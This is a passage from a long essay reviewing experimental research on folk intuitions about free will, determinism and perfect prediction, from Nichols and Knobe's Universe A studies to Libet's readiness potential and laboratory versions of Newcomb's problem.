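Nahmias and Thompson explain the difference by what happens to Jill's reasons. They propose that people hesitate to hold someone responsible when they think that things other than the person's own reasons fully caused the behaviour. A neuroscientist who only watches Jill leaves her reasons for preferring Green in place, while one who changes her vote replaces them with something else. In the second case, 59% of the participants agreed that her reasons played no role. Newcomb's predictor resembles the neuroscientist who only watches, since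 it puts money in a box but does nothing to the player.

### A universe in which everything had to happen

People answer very differently when a story is about nobody in particular. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) reviews this research, including an influential 2007 experiment by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe. Participants read about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, right back to the beginning. If John decides to have French fries at lunch, then, given everything that happened before, his decision "had to happen".

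One group then answered a general question about whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Another group read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of these participants, 72% said he was fully morally responsible. The two majority answers contradict each other, because Bill lives in Universe A.

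The same split appears in other countries. When Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked the general question, 75% of participants in the United States, 72% in India, 68% in Colombia and 63% in Hong Kong gave the incompatibilist answer. Hannikainen and colleagues gave people in 20 countries a story almost identical to Bill's, and participants generally thought he deserved blame and punishment.

Universe A contains no predictor, so the 86% were not reacting to a forecast, but they may have been reacting to the wording. Nichols and Knobe's participants also read about a Universe B, which was like Universe A except that earlier events did not completely cause human decisions. Nahmias and Thompson think this contrast encourages people to conclude that in Universe A decisions happen regardless of anyone's reasons, or even that nobody there really decides anything.

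Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion explained the disagreement, because anger at a murderer might stop people from applying their usual standards. In a further experiment, when the universe was determined, 23% of participants held a tax cheat fully responsible and 64% held a man who sexually assaulted a stranger fully responsible. When the universe was not determined, the figures were 89% and 95%. Nichols and Knobe called the judgments about the assault a performance error. As Kimbrough points out, they meant that a psychological process had gone wrong, and did not claim to have proved the judgments false.

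Later evidence counts against emotion as the main explanation. Inarimori and colleagues describe a study in which patients with a form of dementia that dulls emotional reactions still held particular wrongdoers responsible. They also cite a meta-analysis of 30 studies in which emotion made only a small difference. Emotion also seems unlikely to explain why students say that Jeremy goes jogging of his own free will.

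### Answers that assume decisions do nothing

In 2010, Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray proposed that many people who deny free will in Universe A have confused determinism with bypassing, the idea that a person's beliefs, wants and decisions make no difference to what they do. Determinism doesn't imply bypassing, since a want can have earlier causes and still lead to an act. The complaint "My deciding makes no difference" is an instance of this confusion, and the idle argument depends on the same mistake.

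Participants read about either Universe A or the universe that keeps starting again, in a version that was either general or about a particular person. They then rated seven statements on a six-point scale. Three were about free will, moral responsibility and blame, and the other four measured bypassing. Three of the bypassing statements were that people's decisions, wants or beliefs have "no effect on what they end up doing", and the fourth was that people have no control over what they do.

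The two sets of ratings had a correlation of −0.73, where −1 would mean that one always fell in proportion as the other rose. People who thought that decisions and wants had no effect were much more likely to deny free will and responsibility. Such people were also more common among readers of the general versions, which could explain why general questions produce so many incompatibilist answers. One weakness is the statement about control, because an incompatibilist who understood determinism might also agree that nobody in such a universe has control. The statement may therefore partly measure the judgment that bypassing is supposed to explain.

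A correlation also doesn't show which judgment influences the other. David Rose and Shaun Nichols suggested that people first conclude that nobody in a determined universe is free, and then infer that decisions there do nothing. They ran a similar experiment and used structural equation modelling, which compares how well rival causal diagrams fit a set of answers. The diagram in which denying free will leads to bypassing answers fitted better than the reverse.

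Murray and Nahmias (2012) answered with a more direct test in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*. According to Inarimori and colleagues, Murray and Nahmias rewrote the stories to make clear that determinism does not imply bypassing. In the general versions, bypassing scores fell and ratings of free will and responsibility rose. If people gave bypassing answers only because they denied free will, correcting those answers should not have made them more willing to say that the characters were free. This is better evidence than a comparison of diagrams because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the judgments change. But stressing how much people's decisions matter might also make the characters seem freer in other ways.

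Bypassing may be only part of the explanation. Gunnar Björnsson repeated the experiment with Nichols and Knobe's stories and found that people who answered the general question still attributed less responsibility after he controlled for bypassing. Florian Cova replied that questionnaires measure bypassing imprecisely, because some people who misunderstand determinism will reject the questionnaires' statements about bypassing and some who understand it will accept them. He used a simulation to show that such errors make bypassing appear to explain less than it does.

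Stories about perfect prediction seem less likely to cause the confusion. Only 21% of the students who read about Jill's scanner agreed that her reasons had no effect on what she did while the neuroscientists were predicting it. Nahmias and Thompson found that people who agreed with statements like this also tended to think that the scanner ruled out free will.

### Answers that leave the future open

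People who say that Jeremy is free may also have misunderstood the story. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues looked for intrusion, which means reading chance or open alternatives into a story that has ruled them out. They analysed answers from 1,296 people in the United States, some of whom read about the supercomputer and others about the universe that starts again and again. The stories included human, robot and general versions.

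Participants who read about Jeremy rated how likely he was to do something different from what the computer predicted, on a slider from 0 to 100. The right answer is 0, but half of the participants who read about a particular person or robot gave a higher number, as did 64% of those who read a general version.

People who left some chance open were more likely to see free will. In the stories about a particular person or robot, 52% of them said the character was free, compared with 27% of those who answered 0. In the general versions, the figures were 45% and 13%. Among participants who read about a human being and gave the right answer, only 39% judged that he was free, compared with Nahmias and colleagues' original figure of 76% for the robbery.

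Nadelhoffer and colleagues found more statistical support for the idea that people assume a human being is free and then adjust the story to fit than for the idea that they call Jeremy free because they think he might defy the computer. Participants gave the robots both less free will and less chance of departing from the prediction, which supports this interpretation. According to Inarimori and colleagues' summary, Clark, Winegard and Baumeister proposed in 2019 that people call determined agents free and responsible partly because they want to be able to hold others responsible.

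A compatibilist can object that some of the statements Nadelhoffer and colleagues used to detect intrusion are true. One was that Jeremy "has the ability to change his mind", and a compatibilist would say he does, in the sense that he would change it if he had a reason to. The researchers reply that a robot would also act differently if its past had been different, yet people are less willing to say a robot can do otherwise. They also rely mainly on the question about chances, which is harder to interpret this way.

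Some participants may have put the chance of a wrong prediction above 0 because they doubted that any machine is always right, without believing that human choices are undetermined. Among those who read about the supercomputer and a particular individual, 77% thought that the story was impossible. The researchers counted every answer above 0 as intrusion, even one of 5%. But participants who doubted the machine were not judging someone who faces a perfect predictor, so their answers are little evidence about whether perfect prediction seems compatible with free will.

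Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, had already found similar misreadings of the brain-scanner story. In the first of their six experiments, 94% of participants said that Jill's vote was free when the scientists only predicted it, and none said so when the scientists manipulated it. Of those who called the predicted vote free, 69% said that she could have voted for someone else after the brain activity had occurred, and 84% said that she could have changed her mind after becoming aware of how she would vote. The story stayed on the screen while participants answered.

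The 84% may not have been making a mistake. In Nahmias and Thompson's text, Jill sometimes does change her mind at the last second and the scientists foresee it, so a careful reader could say that she was able to change it. Rose and colleagues later used a simpler story in which Jill presses a button with her left hand, as the scanner predicted. Nearly everyone (97%) said that she chose freely, but only 24% of them thought that she could have used her right hand after the brain activity occurred. That was close to the 29% among people who denied that she was free when scientists had manipulated her. So on this question, people who called Jill free were no more likely to misread the story than people who denied it.

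Their fifth experiment gives clearer evidence. The 68 participants rated how much they agreed that someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to press with the right hand. Those who had read the prediction story leaned towards agreement, with an average of 5.2 out of 7. They can't have been imagining that Jill's brain activity would have been different too, because the statement holds it fixed.

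Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis found in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* that intrusion also affects judgments about Universe A. Inarimori and colleagues report that only 19 of 377 participants failed a basic question about whether earlier events completely cause everything in Universe A. The researchers then gave one group four statements that are false if determinism is true, such as that it was open to John not to have French fries at the exact moment he chose them. In this group, 67% agreed with at least one statement, and agreement correlated at 0.70 with judging people in Universe A responsible. Of the participants given statements about bypassing, 98% accepted at least one, as did 95% of those given statements about fatalism.

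These figures are somewhat too high as a measure of confusion, because agreeing even slightly with just one of the four intrusion statements counted as an error. One of those statements was that John could have decided against the fries even though earlier events completely caused his decision, and many compatibilist philosophers would accept that in some sense. Still, people clearly can repeat that earlier events cause everything and, a moment later, treat a decision as open.

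*Do People Understand Determinism?*, by Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, compared the two kinds of error. According to Inarimori and colleagues, it found that intrusion affected people's judgments more than bypassing did. But intrusion can't explain why people excuse everyone in Universe A yet blame Bill, because it was more common in general stories than in stories about particular people, and fewer people see free will in general stories.

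### Free will no matter what

A more sceptical suggestion is that many people would call a person free whatever a story contained. To test this, Feltz and Millan (2015, *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions*) wrote stories that they meant to be fatalist, meaning that an act would happen regardless of what anyone wanted or decided. In one, which Inarimori and colleagues quote, biblical scholars believe that God knows every decision long before anyone makes it, and a man murders his wife so that he can marry his lover. Participants had to assume that God's knowledge made it impossible for him not to kill her.

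On average, people still attributed free will and moral responsibility to John. Those who did also tended to say that people in determined universes were free. Feltz and Millan concluded that many apparent compatibilists have no view about determinism in particular, because they would make the same judgment about someone fated to act.

James Andow and Florian Cova answered that the stories allow John's desires to cause his actions in the ordinary way. For example, he kills his wife because he wants to marry someone else. They found that people who called such a character free often thought that his mental states had affected his behaviour. When they added a statement that the character's mental states played no causal role, most people denied that he was free or responsible.

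Their reply is convincing, and it changes what the original result is evidence for. John's act, like Jones's mowing in Pike's argument, is foreseen but not fated to happen whatever he decides. The experiment therefore asked about a perfect predictor, and a large share of participants said that the person was free even though the forecast had made it impossible for him to do otherwise.

Other results show that people do not always attribute free will. About 80% said Jill lacked it when neuroscientists altered her brain activity. Nahmias and Thompson also cite an experiment by Alfred Mele in which 79% said that people on a drug that made them compliant lacked free will.

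### Confusion or conviction

In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe (2025) argues that people who say that beliefs and values have no effect in a determined universe mean it, and are not making an error that a clearer story would correct. If they misunderstood determinism, they should make the same mistake about machines, but they say that a computer's output in such a universe would still depend on its data and code. They also think that a person there could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist it. Knobe concludes that people see determinism as a threat to ordinary human agency, and that researchers should study this belief instead of revising their stories to eliminate it.

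Samuel Murray replied in the comments that people's answers contradict each other. In a study he ran with Nadelhoffer and Dykhuis, a fair number of participants agreed both that a person would do something "no matter what" and that there was a slight chance he could have chosen not to, even if everything before his decision had been exactly the same. Murray thinks this suggests that people who haven't studied philosophy have no concept of determinism. Knobe thinks they have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, but don't spend decades trying to resolve them. Both accepted that inconsistent answers alone can't show which explanation is right.

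Researchers might make progress by teaching people what determinism means before asking for their opinion. Oisín Deery, Matthew Bedke and Shaun Nichols have done this by having participants read a definition with examples and answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Inarimori and colleagues doubt that a short lesson will be enough, because people seem to believe very deeply that human actions are open.

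Perfect prediction is easier to understand than determinism. In Nadelhoffer and colleagues' experiment, 93% of participants correctly identified the features that made the story deterministic, such as the computer's ability to deduce the future. The researchers think that people understand the idea of a perfect prediction but doubt that a computer could ever make one. Murray's worry is therefore less serious for judgments about predictors than for those about Universe A, although the answers about Jeremy's chances show that people can understand an assumption without sticking to it.

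### Judging someone else's choice

Most of these studies ask people to judge fictional characters, such as Jeremy, Jill, Bill and John. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* also used stories about the participants themselves. The researchers pointed out two meanings of "could have done otherwise". In an undetermined universe, a person could act differently even if everything before the act stayed the same, but in a determined one, something earlier would have to be different too. After this explanation, participants gave largely incompatibilist answers. The favourable verdicts on Jeremy and Jill may therefore be partly due to nobody pointing out which kind of ability the two lack.

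Even when a story is about the reader, the reader is judging an imagined act, which is different from choosing in front of a predictor and feeling more or less in control. It is also easier to understand why Jeremy robs the bank than to decide whether to rob one. A reader who knows how the story ends can say that he acted on his own motives without having to consider whether it was worthwhile for him to think about it first.

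Jeremy also differs from a player in Newcomb's problem in what he knows. The researchers told participants to assume that he did not know about the prediction, so he has no reason to wonder whether his decision is already settled. Jill knows that neuroscientists are reading her brain, but what she gets from voting does not depend on their forecast. The player knows that a forecast has already determined what is in the closed box. So someone who agrees that Jeremy and Jill are free could still feel, as a player, that there is no point in deliberating.

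## How does being predicted affect the feeling of control?

When a player in Newcomb's problem, whose choice has already been predicted, says "there is nothing left to choose," this may express a feeling as much as a conclusion. Two feelings could be involved. One is the feeling that several options are open. The other is the feeling of controlling an action and its effects, which psychologists call the sense of agency. People can have one without the other. For example, a diver who has decided to jump may no longer feel that she could climb back down, yet still feel in full control of the jump.

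### What deciding feels like

*The Experience of Free Agency* (Deery and Nahmias, 2023) describes a parent who is about to play soccer with the children on a day off when a colleague calls from work. The parent can press green to answer or red to decline. Both options seem possible, and the choice seems to be up to the parent.

Philosophers disagree about what the feeling of control includes. John Searle thought that people sense they could be doing something else "all other conditions remaining the same". If so, the feeling is mistaken in a determined world. John Stuart Mill did not find this in his own experience. When he imagined having committed a murder instead of refraining from it, he always imagined that something had been different beforehand, such as a stronger desire or knowledge he had lacked. On Mill's description, the feeling could be accurate even if a predictor knew all his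 desires and how strong they were.

In 2004, Nahmias and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult decision and say what they meant by "I could have chosen otherwise". Most agreed with Mill that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different. Deery, Bedke and Nichols objected in *Phenomenal Abilities* (2013) that these people were interpreting a past decision, not describing what it is like to make one. Difficult decisions may also be a special case. When Martin Luther reportedly said "I can do no other", he may have been expressing commitment to his cause without denying that the decision was up to him.

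Deery and colleagues ran three online studies. They first asked participants whether it felt as though they could take either of two options, and nearly all agreed. They then gave those participants their short lesson on determinism, which they called "causal completeness". Everyone who passed rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that causal completeness conflicted with what they had said about their options.

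| Choice | Participants | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining steering a sled left or right | 27 | 4.93 |
| Imagining a sled ride that took place years ago | 45 | 5.24 |
| Imagining a gift to one of two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
| Directing a real 50 cents to one of two tree charities | 37 | 5.78 |
| Directing a real 50 cents to trees or to children with cancer | 40 | 5.85 |
| Pressing one of two buttons, one of which paid 5 cents | 41 | 5.34 |

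Every average is above the midpoint of 4, but the wording of the questions may have raised the averages. In the charity and button studies, participants rated the statement that if causal completeness is true, they "couldn't really have chosen differently". They had just learned that in such a world decisions "had to happen", so they could have agreed without thinking about how the choice had felt. Deery and colleagues reply that the sled questions avoided this wording by asking whether something was "mistaken" about how the decision felt or about what the participant had said. Those questions produced the two lowest averages.

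The researchers wanted to rule out that options feel open only because people do not know what will happen. They asked another 38 participants whether causal completeness would mean that they had known in advance which button paid the bonus. The average answer was 2.66, so participants saw no conflict between determinism and ignorance. But the study did not ask whether they would have known which button they were going to press. Not knowing which option you will take is called epistemic openness, and it could still be what makes options feel open.

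Terry Horgan, whose view Deery and Nahmias discuss, thinks that people who find determinism at odds with their experience are misinterpreting that experience. They do not experience their choice as determined, and they wrongly conclude that they experience it as *not* determined. This is like failing to hear anyone in the next room and concluding that you heard that the room was empty.

Oisín Deery has since offered an explanation based on how people plan. To work out what a light switch does, you imagine it up and then down, and ignore whatever would normally lead someone to flip it. The parent with the phone does the same, imagining what would follow from answering and from declining. While the parent compares the two, the choice seems able to go either way. Someone who thinks of the same choice as part of a determined world sees only one possible result. Jenann Ismael compares the apparent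 clash between these two ways of thinking to the difference between seeing a building from close up and from far away.

If Deery is right, a perfect predictor is disconcerting because the player has to think of the choice as the predictor does, with one possible result, and then imagine both results in order to choose. A player who switches between these views may feel that the predictor has removed an option, even though nothing about the boxes or the player's abilities has changed.

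### Machines that read a choice and machines that steer one

Readers of Jill's story treated having one's actions predicted very differently from being made to act. The psychologist Jay Olson and colleagues at McGill University looked for the same difference in people's own experience. They told 60 participants that a brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts, according to The Psychologist's *Using a cocktail of magic and fMRI, psychologists implanted thoughts* (2016). The scanner was actually a mock one, of the sort that laboratories use to rehearse experiments.

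In the mind-reading task, each participant silently thought of a two-digit number. The scanner appeared to identify it, and a researcher appeared to write the result on a clipboard. The participant then said the number aloud, and the researcher turned the clipboard round to show the same number. This was a conjuring trick in which the researcher probably wrote the number just after hearing it, using a bit of pencil lead hidden on a false thumb tip. The mind-influencing task used the same trick, but the researchers said that the machine would put a number into the participant's mind, and they pretended to write it down first.

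Participants chose freely in both tasks, but when they believed the machine was influencing them, they felt less control over the number and took longer to choose it. A second experiment gave the same results, and in its interviews people described "some kind of force" or said that a number had "popped in". The researchers left out the few who doubted the machine's influence, so the results apply to people who believed in it. In Splinter's *Scientists tricked people into thinking a machine implanted thoughts in their brain*, Olson describes these people as sceptical psychology students who drew the most reasonable conclusion from what they had seen and heard.

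Believing that a machine caused a choice therefore reduces felt control more than believing that it knew the choice. The experiment can't show whether the second belief reduces felt control at all, because participants never chose numbers without a machine. The mind-reading scanner also seemed to detect a number that the participant had already thought of, rather than predict it. A closer test of prediction would have the researcher write down the number before the participant chose one, and say that the machine had only forecast the choice.

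People seem to infer outside influence largely from what they have been told. Eckstein, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Induced feelings of external influence during instructed imaginations in healthy subjects*, asked 60 people to imagine things while someone supposedly tried to influence them through a weak electric current, eye contact or a touch on the hand. All three set-ups made people feel influenced. A follow-up study, *Increased feelings of external influence during instructed imaginations*, repeated the procedure with patients and a healthy comparison group. In both studies, healthy participants responded more to what they were told than to the physical set-up. In the follow-up, participants could not tell better than chance when someone was really trying to influence them, but they felt more influence when they assumed that someone was. A player who thinks of a forecast as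 "forcing" the choice might feel pushed for the same reason.

A sham mind-reading machine can change how people describe themselves. Olson and Cyr (2022), in *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic*, convinced 59 participants that a device could detect their preferences and deeper attitudes. It then gave them a random verdict on their attitudes towards charity. About 80% came up with reasons why the verdict made sense, and their stated attitudes moved towards it, but the amounts they donated did not change.

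### When the feeling of control is wrong

People can also feel more control than they have. Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, describes an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues in which a participant and an assistant posing as another participant moved a cursor together around a screen full of pictures. The participant heard words through headphones and, after each stop, rated from 0 to 100 how much they had intended it. When the assistant secretly influenced the stop, the average rating was 44 if the participant had heard the pictured object's name 30 seconds before the stop, but 60 if they had heard it 5 seconds before. Stops that the assistant left to the participant had a slightly lower average of 56.

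In the other experiment, participants looked in a mirror while someone behind them put gloved hands where their own would normally be. Those who heard each instruction as the hands carried it out rated their control over the arms at 3.00 out of 7, compared with 2.05 for those who heard nothing. Wegner concluded that the experience of will can arise even when a person's thoughts did not cause the action. Shepherd accepts that the experience is malleable but points out that vision is too, and nobody thinks people are systematically wrong about what they see. A rating of 3.00 is also still low, so most participants were not fooled into thinking they controlled the arms.

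Both experiments suggest that people feel responsible for an action partly because they had a matching thought shortly before it. A secret forecast does not change this, because the player still thinks of taking one box and then takes it. The sense of agency should therefore survive unless the player starts to suspect that the predictor is steering the choice.

Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026), in *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, go much further and propose that the whole experience of free will is a learned mistake. They did not run an experiment to test this hypothesis. They assume that all actions are determined and ask why people would feel free anyway. They base their explanation on B. F. Skinner's 1948 experiment with pigeons, in which a clock delivered food at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Each bird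 began to repeat whatever it had been doing just before the food arrived, such as turning round or swinging its head. Kansala and colleagues think something similar happens when people act. In their account, unconscious brain activity produces both the feeling of deciding and the movement. Because the feeling comes just before the movement, and the brain's reward system reinforces the pairing, people learn to treat the feeling as the cause.

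In one experiment, researchers magnetically stimulated one side of the brain while people chose which index finger to move. The stimulation reliably made people move the finger on the opposite side, yet they felt that they had chosen freely. Olson's participants, by contrast, had control but felt that they lacked it. Together, these results show that people's feeling of control is an unreliable guide to whether something is steering their choices.

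They do not show that conscious decisions never have any effect. Kansala and colleagues infer this mainly from studies in which brain activity predicted an action before the person was aware of deciding. The accuracy of those predictions therefore matters to their argument, and to anyone who first became uneasy about predictors after reading a headline about brain scans.

### How well brain activity has predicted choices

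In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to note on a clock when they felt the urge. They reported feeling it about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but a change in the brain's electrical activity, known as the readiness potential, began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that the brain starts to prepare a decision at least 350 milliseconds before the person is aware of it.

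Chun Siong Soon and colleagues later tried to predict *which* option people would choose. Their participants spontaneously decided whether to add or subtract numbers on a screen. According to Shepherd, brain activity up to four seconds before the decision predicted their choice with 59.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Aaron Schurger, Adina Roskies and Uri Maoz argue in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* that a prediction that is right 60% of the time may reflect a leaning instead of a decision. They add that it would be strange if preferences did not make some choices predictable, and they ask whether it undermines your free will if someone predicts that you will brush your teeth before bed. In their view, anything short of nearly perfect accuracy is hard to interpret.

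Researchers have predicted decisions more accurately over shorter periods. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) recorded from individual neurons in people who had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. They could predict an impending decision to move with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the time at which the patients reported making it. But they were predicting only that a finger movement was coming, and its timing had no consequences.

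Choices with consequences may work differently. Maoz and colleagues (2019) had people choose between charities. The usual readiness potential appeared when the choice made no difference to what either charity would receive, but it was absent when the choice could determine which charity got $1,000. We may therefore learn little from Libet's results about how someone decides between $1 million and $1,000.

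Schurger has also questioned whether the readiness potential is a sign of preparation. He and his colleagues suggest that it reflects random fluctuations in brain activity, and that a person moves when the activity happens to cross a threshold. On this interpretation, the brain has not decided anything at 550 milliseconds, because the same rise could have died away without a movement. In a small experiment whose result is broadly consistent with this interpretation, Han-Gue Jo and colleagues asked an expert meditator to notice the urge to flex and then wait. The meditator held off for up to three seconds.

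A predictor that is right 60% of the time would be accurate enough for Newcomb's problem, but it would not support the feeling that only one choice is possible, because it would be wrong four times in ten. Still, Schurger, Roskies and Maoz regularly receive emails from people who have read that neuroscience has disproved free will, and the emails are often desperate.

### Betting on a die that has already landed

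A player might also feel powerless because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't. Researchers can study this with dice, without a predictor. A gambler who bets after a throw but before seeing the result has the same chance of winning as one who bets beforehand.

Strickland, Lewicki and Katz (1966) found that people bet more on dice before the throw than after it, when the result was still hidden. Rothbart and Snyder (1970) found the same, and also that people were more confident before the throw. One explanation is that people half believe they can influence a die that has not landed yet. But most people also prefer to guess beforehand about the sex of a child or somebody else's throw, where influence is much harder to imagine. They may find predicting an event more exciting than guessing at one that has already happened.

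More recent experiments have not consistently found the effect. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, ran two online lotteries with about 800 participants each. Everyone chose or was assigned three numbers from 1 to 6 and won 20 cents if the computer picked one of them. Some got their numbers before the draw, others after it but before seeing the result. In the first lottery, people who chose their own numbers rated their chances at 5.60 out of 9 before the draw and 5.38 after it. In the second, these participants' confidence was slightly higher after the draw (4.59 out of 7) than before it (4.49).

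Schütze, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control*, found the opposite of the 1966 result in one part of an experiment with 420 students. They could buy up to ten tickets for a lottery decided by a real die, with a 50% chance of winning. When the experimenter had set the winning numbers, students bought an average of 3.71 tickets after the hidden throw and 2.63 before it. When students picked the winning numbers themselves, timing made no clear difference (4.20 after, 4.46 before). The effect of timing was also not statistically significant when all four groups were analysed together. Schütze and colleagues doubt that ticket sales measure a belief in control, since people may buy more for emotional reasons.

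Timing may matter more when the unknown fact is another person's decision. *An illusion of control modulates the reluctance to tempt fate* (2011) describes a 1998 experiment by Morris, Sim and Girotto with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People cooperated more when their opponent had not yet chosen than when the opponent had already made a choice they could not see. The opponent would not learn their choice in either case, so cooperating could not influence what the opponent did, though people may have felt at some level that it could.

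There is little reason to think that people reliably feel less in control when an outcome is settled but hidden. The dice experiments also match only part of Newcomb's problem. A hidden die is like the contents of the closed box, which the player cannot change. But nothing in the experiments corresponds to the choice of boxes, because nobody told the gamblers that their bets were already certain.

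### From "it is settled" to "why bother?"

In *Determinism, Self-Efficacy, and the Phenomenology of Free Will* (2009), Richard Holton tries to explain how people get from determinism to resignation. He starts from the effort people feel when they keep a resolution. If someone who is trying not to smoke hears that everything is determined, she may conclude that she will either smoke or not smoke, however hard she tries. This is the idle argument again, and it confuses determinism with fatalism. But it can still weaken her confidence that trying will work, and if she stops trying, she is more likely to smoke. This can happen even if she has no theory about whether determinism is compatible with moral responsibility.

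In *From Determinism to Resignation; and How to Stop It* (2013), Holton still thought that the step from determinism to resignation was a mistake, but he found a parallel argument from predictability more plausible. If it is possible to know now what the smoker will do tonight, she will find it harder to see what is left for her to decide. This may be why a perfect predictor bothers people who are not troubled by the idea that their choices have causes. But Chrysippus's reply still applies, because a perfect predictor will have foreseen her effort too.

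Psychologists have tested whether people behave differently when their belief in free will weakens. Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, had 30 students read either a passage denying free will or a neutral passage about consciousness. The students then did mental arithmetic on a computer. The researchers said a fault would make it show each answer unless the students pressed the space bar. Those who had read that free will is an illusion pressed it less often, which the researchers counted as cheating. In a second experiment, people who had read statements supporting determinism paid themselves more for their supposedly correct answers.

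Other researchers could not reproduce the arithmetic result. After one failed replication in 2015, Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues (2020) tried again with 621 participants, using both the earlier materials and a version that was easier to understand. The difference in cheating was 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But the passages had barely changed what people believed about free will, so the experiment could not show how people behave when they doubt it.

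*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow et al., 2023) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will reduced people's belief in it by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. After correcting for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found little evidence that this changed how people behaved. That counts against the claim that reading a few paragraphs about determinism makes people cheat. Holton's smoker is a harder case to test, because she has to believe that her effort is useless at the moment she needs to make it.

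## What do people choose when a prediction has already fixed the payoff?

Researchers have also studied what people do when a payoff is already settled and their choice can only be a sign of what it is. Many people in these experiments try to choose the option that signals a good payoff, as though they could still influence something they know is fixed, and some forgo money to do it. People who believed they had nothing left to choose might instead give up or pick at random.

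### Cold water and healthy hearts

*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports an early experiment of this kind, though it had no predictor. The researchers had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water, exercise, and then put the forearm back in the water. Before the second immersion, they told some students that people with a long life expectancy can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and told the others that such people can bear it for less time. According to the Stanford University News Service, the students thought the difference depended on which of two types of heart a person had.

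Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they believed was healthy. Keeping an arm in cold water can't change what type of heart someone has, so the students behaved like the son in Nozick's story, who plays baseball because that would be a more favorable sign about who his father is. But most of them denied trying to influence the result, and the few who admitted it were less confident in the diagnosis. Tversky said that denying the attempt to yourself is "an essential step" towards concluding that you are healthy, presumably because you learn little about your heart by staying in the water on purpose.

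In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a perfect predictor also foresees choices that people make because they would be a sign of good news. A player who takes one box only because one-boxers get rich will still find the million, and has no need to hide the motive.

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, propose that people can deceive themselves in this way only when the situation is vague enough for them to mistake a deliberate act for something they merely observed. A student who stays in the water a few seconds longer can put it down to the water feeling less cold this time, but it would be hard to leave $1,000 on a table without noticing that you had decided to.

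In Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Under one theory, students could imagine that by voting they would induce like-minded people to vote too. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote than those who read the other, although a single vote had the same effect under both.

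Both results count against the idea that people give up once they think an outcome is settled. Calvinists believed that God had already chosen who would be saved, yet they thought it essential to do good works as a sign that they were among the chosen. According to the Stanford University News Service, Tversky and Quattrone argued in 1985 that this could motivate a Calvinist more than a Catholic, because a Catholic can make up for a sin, while a single sin shows a Calvinist that he is not among the chosen. If the idle argument described how people behave, the Calvinist would be less motivated than the Catholic.

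### Newcomb's problem in the laboratory

In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study of Newcomb's problem, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. Greene, Latham and colleagues point out in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (2024) that these participants may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction. Shafir and Tversky tried to rule this out in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) by making the predictor a fictitious computer program that based its predictions on an existing database. Of their 40 participants, 65% still took one box.

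Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking, which means acting as if you could influence something you know is settled. People who think this way don't believe their choice can put money in the box, and they would say so if asked.

Shafir and Tversky found that many people playing the prisoner's dilemma betrayed their opponent when they knew the opponent had betrayed them, and when they knew the opponent had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know what the opponent had done. This violates the sure-thing principle. Under that principle, people who would make the same choice whatever the answer to a question should also make it before they know the answer. A player in Newcomb's problem who would take both boxes after seeing the million, and also after seeing an empty box, violates the principle by taking only one box when the contents are hidden. Shafir and Tversky's explanation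 is that people who are uncertain often don't think through each possibility.

The researchers inferred quasi-magical thinking from people's choices. They assumed that nobody has grounds for taking one box unless causes can work backwards. Followers of evidential decision theory reject this assumption, so someone who took one box may have just accepted the evidential argument.

Greene and colleagues suspect that people use an unspoken rule of thumb that two things that nearly always go together must be causally connected. They ran two online experiments in which a game show offered participants $1,000. A machine that had made two million predictions without a mistake had already predicted whether they would take the money. If it predicted that they would refuse, the show had already paid $1 million into their bank account. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to taking one box.

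In the first experiment, 84 of 99 participants (85%) refused the money. In the second, 31 of 92 (34%) did. For the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying that the machine collected its information before the show. They also recruited people through a different website and changed the questions that checked participants' understanding of the rules. The original questions covered only what people would receive if the machine was right, and the new ones also covered what would happen if it was wrong.

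Greene and colleagues think that the new questions caused most of the difference by drawing attention to the fact that a person's choice can't affect whether the money is there. This is plausible, but three things changed at once, so the comparison can't confirm it. Both experiments also excluded about 71% of participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, so the results describe an unusually careful minority.

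The extra questions were about results that could not occur with a perfect predictor. Working out what they would get if the machine was wrong may have made participants more inclined to treat it as fallible, despite its record. The experiment therefore shows how easily people can be led to think about all four results, but not what they would do if they were certain that only two were possible.

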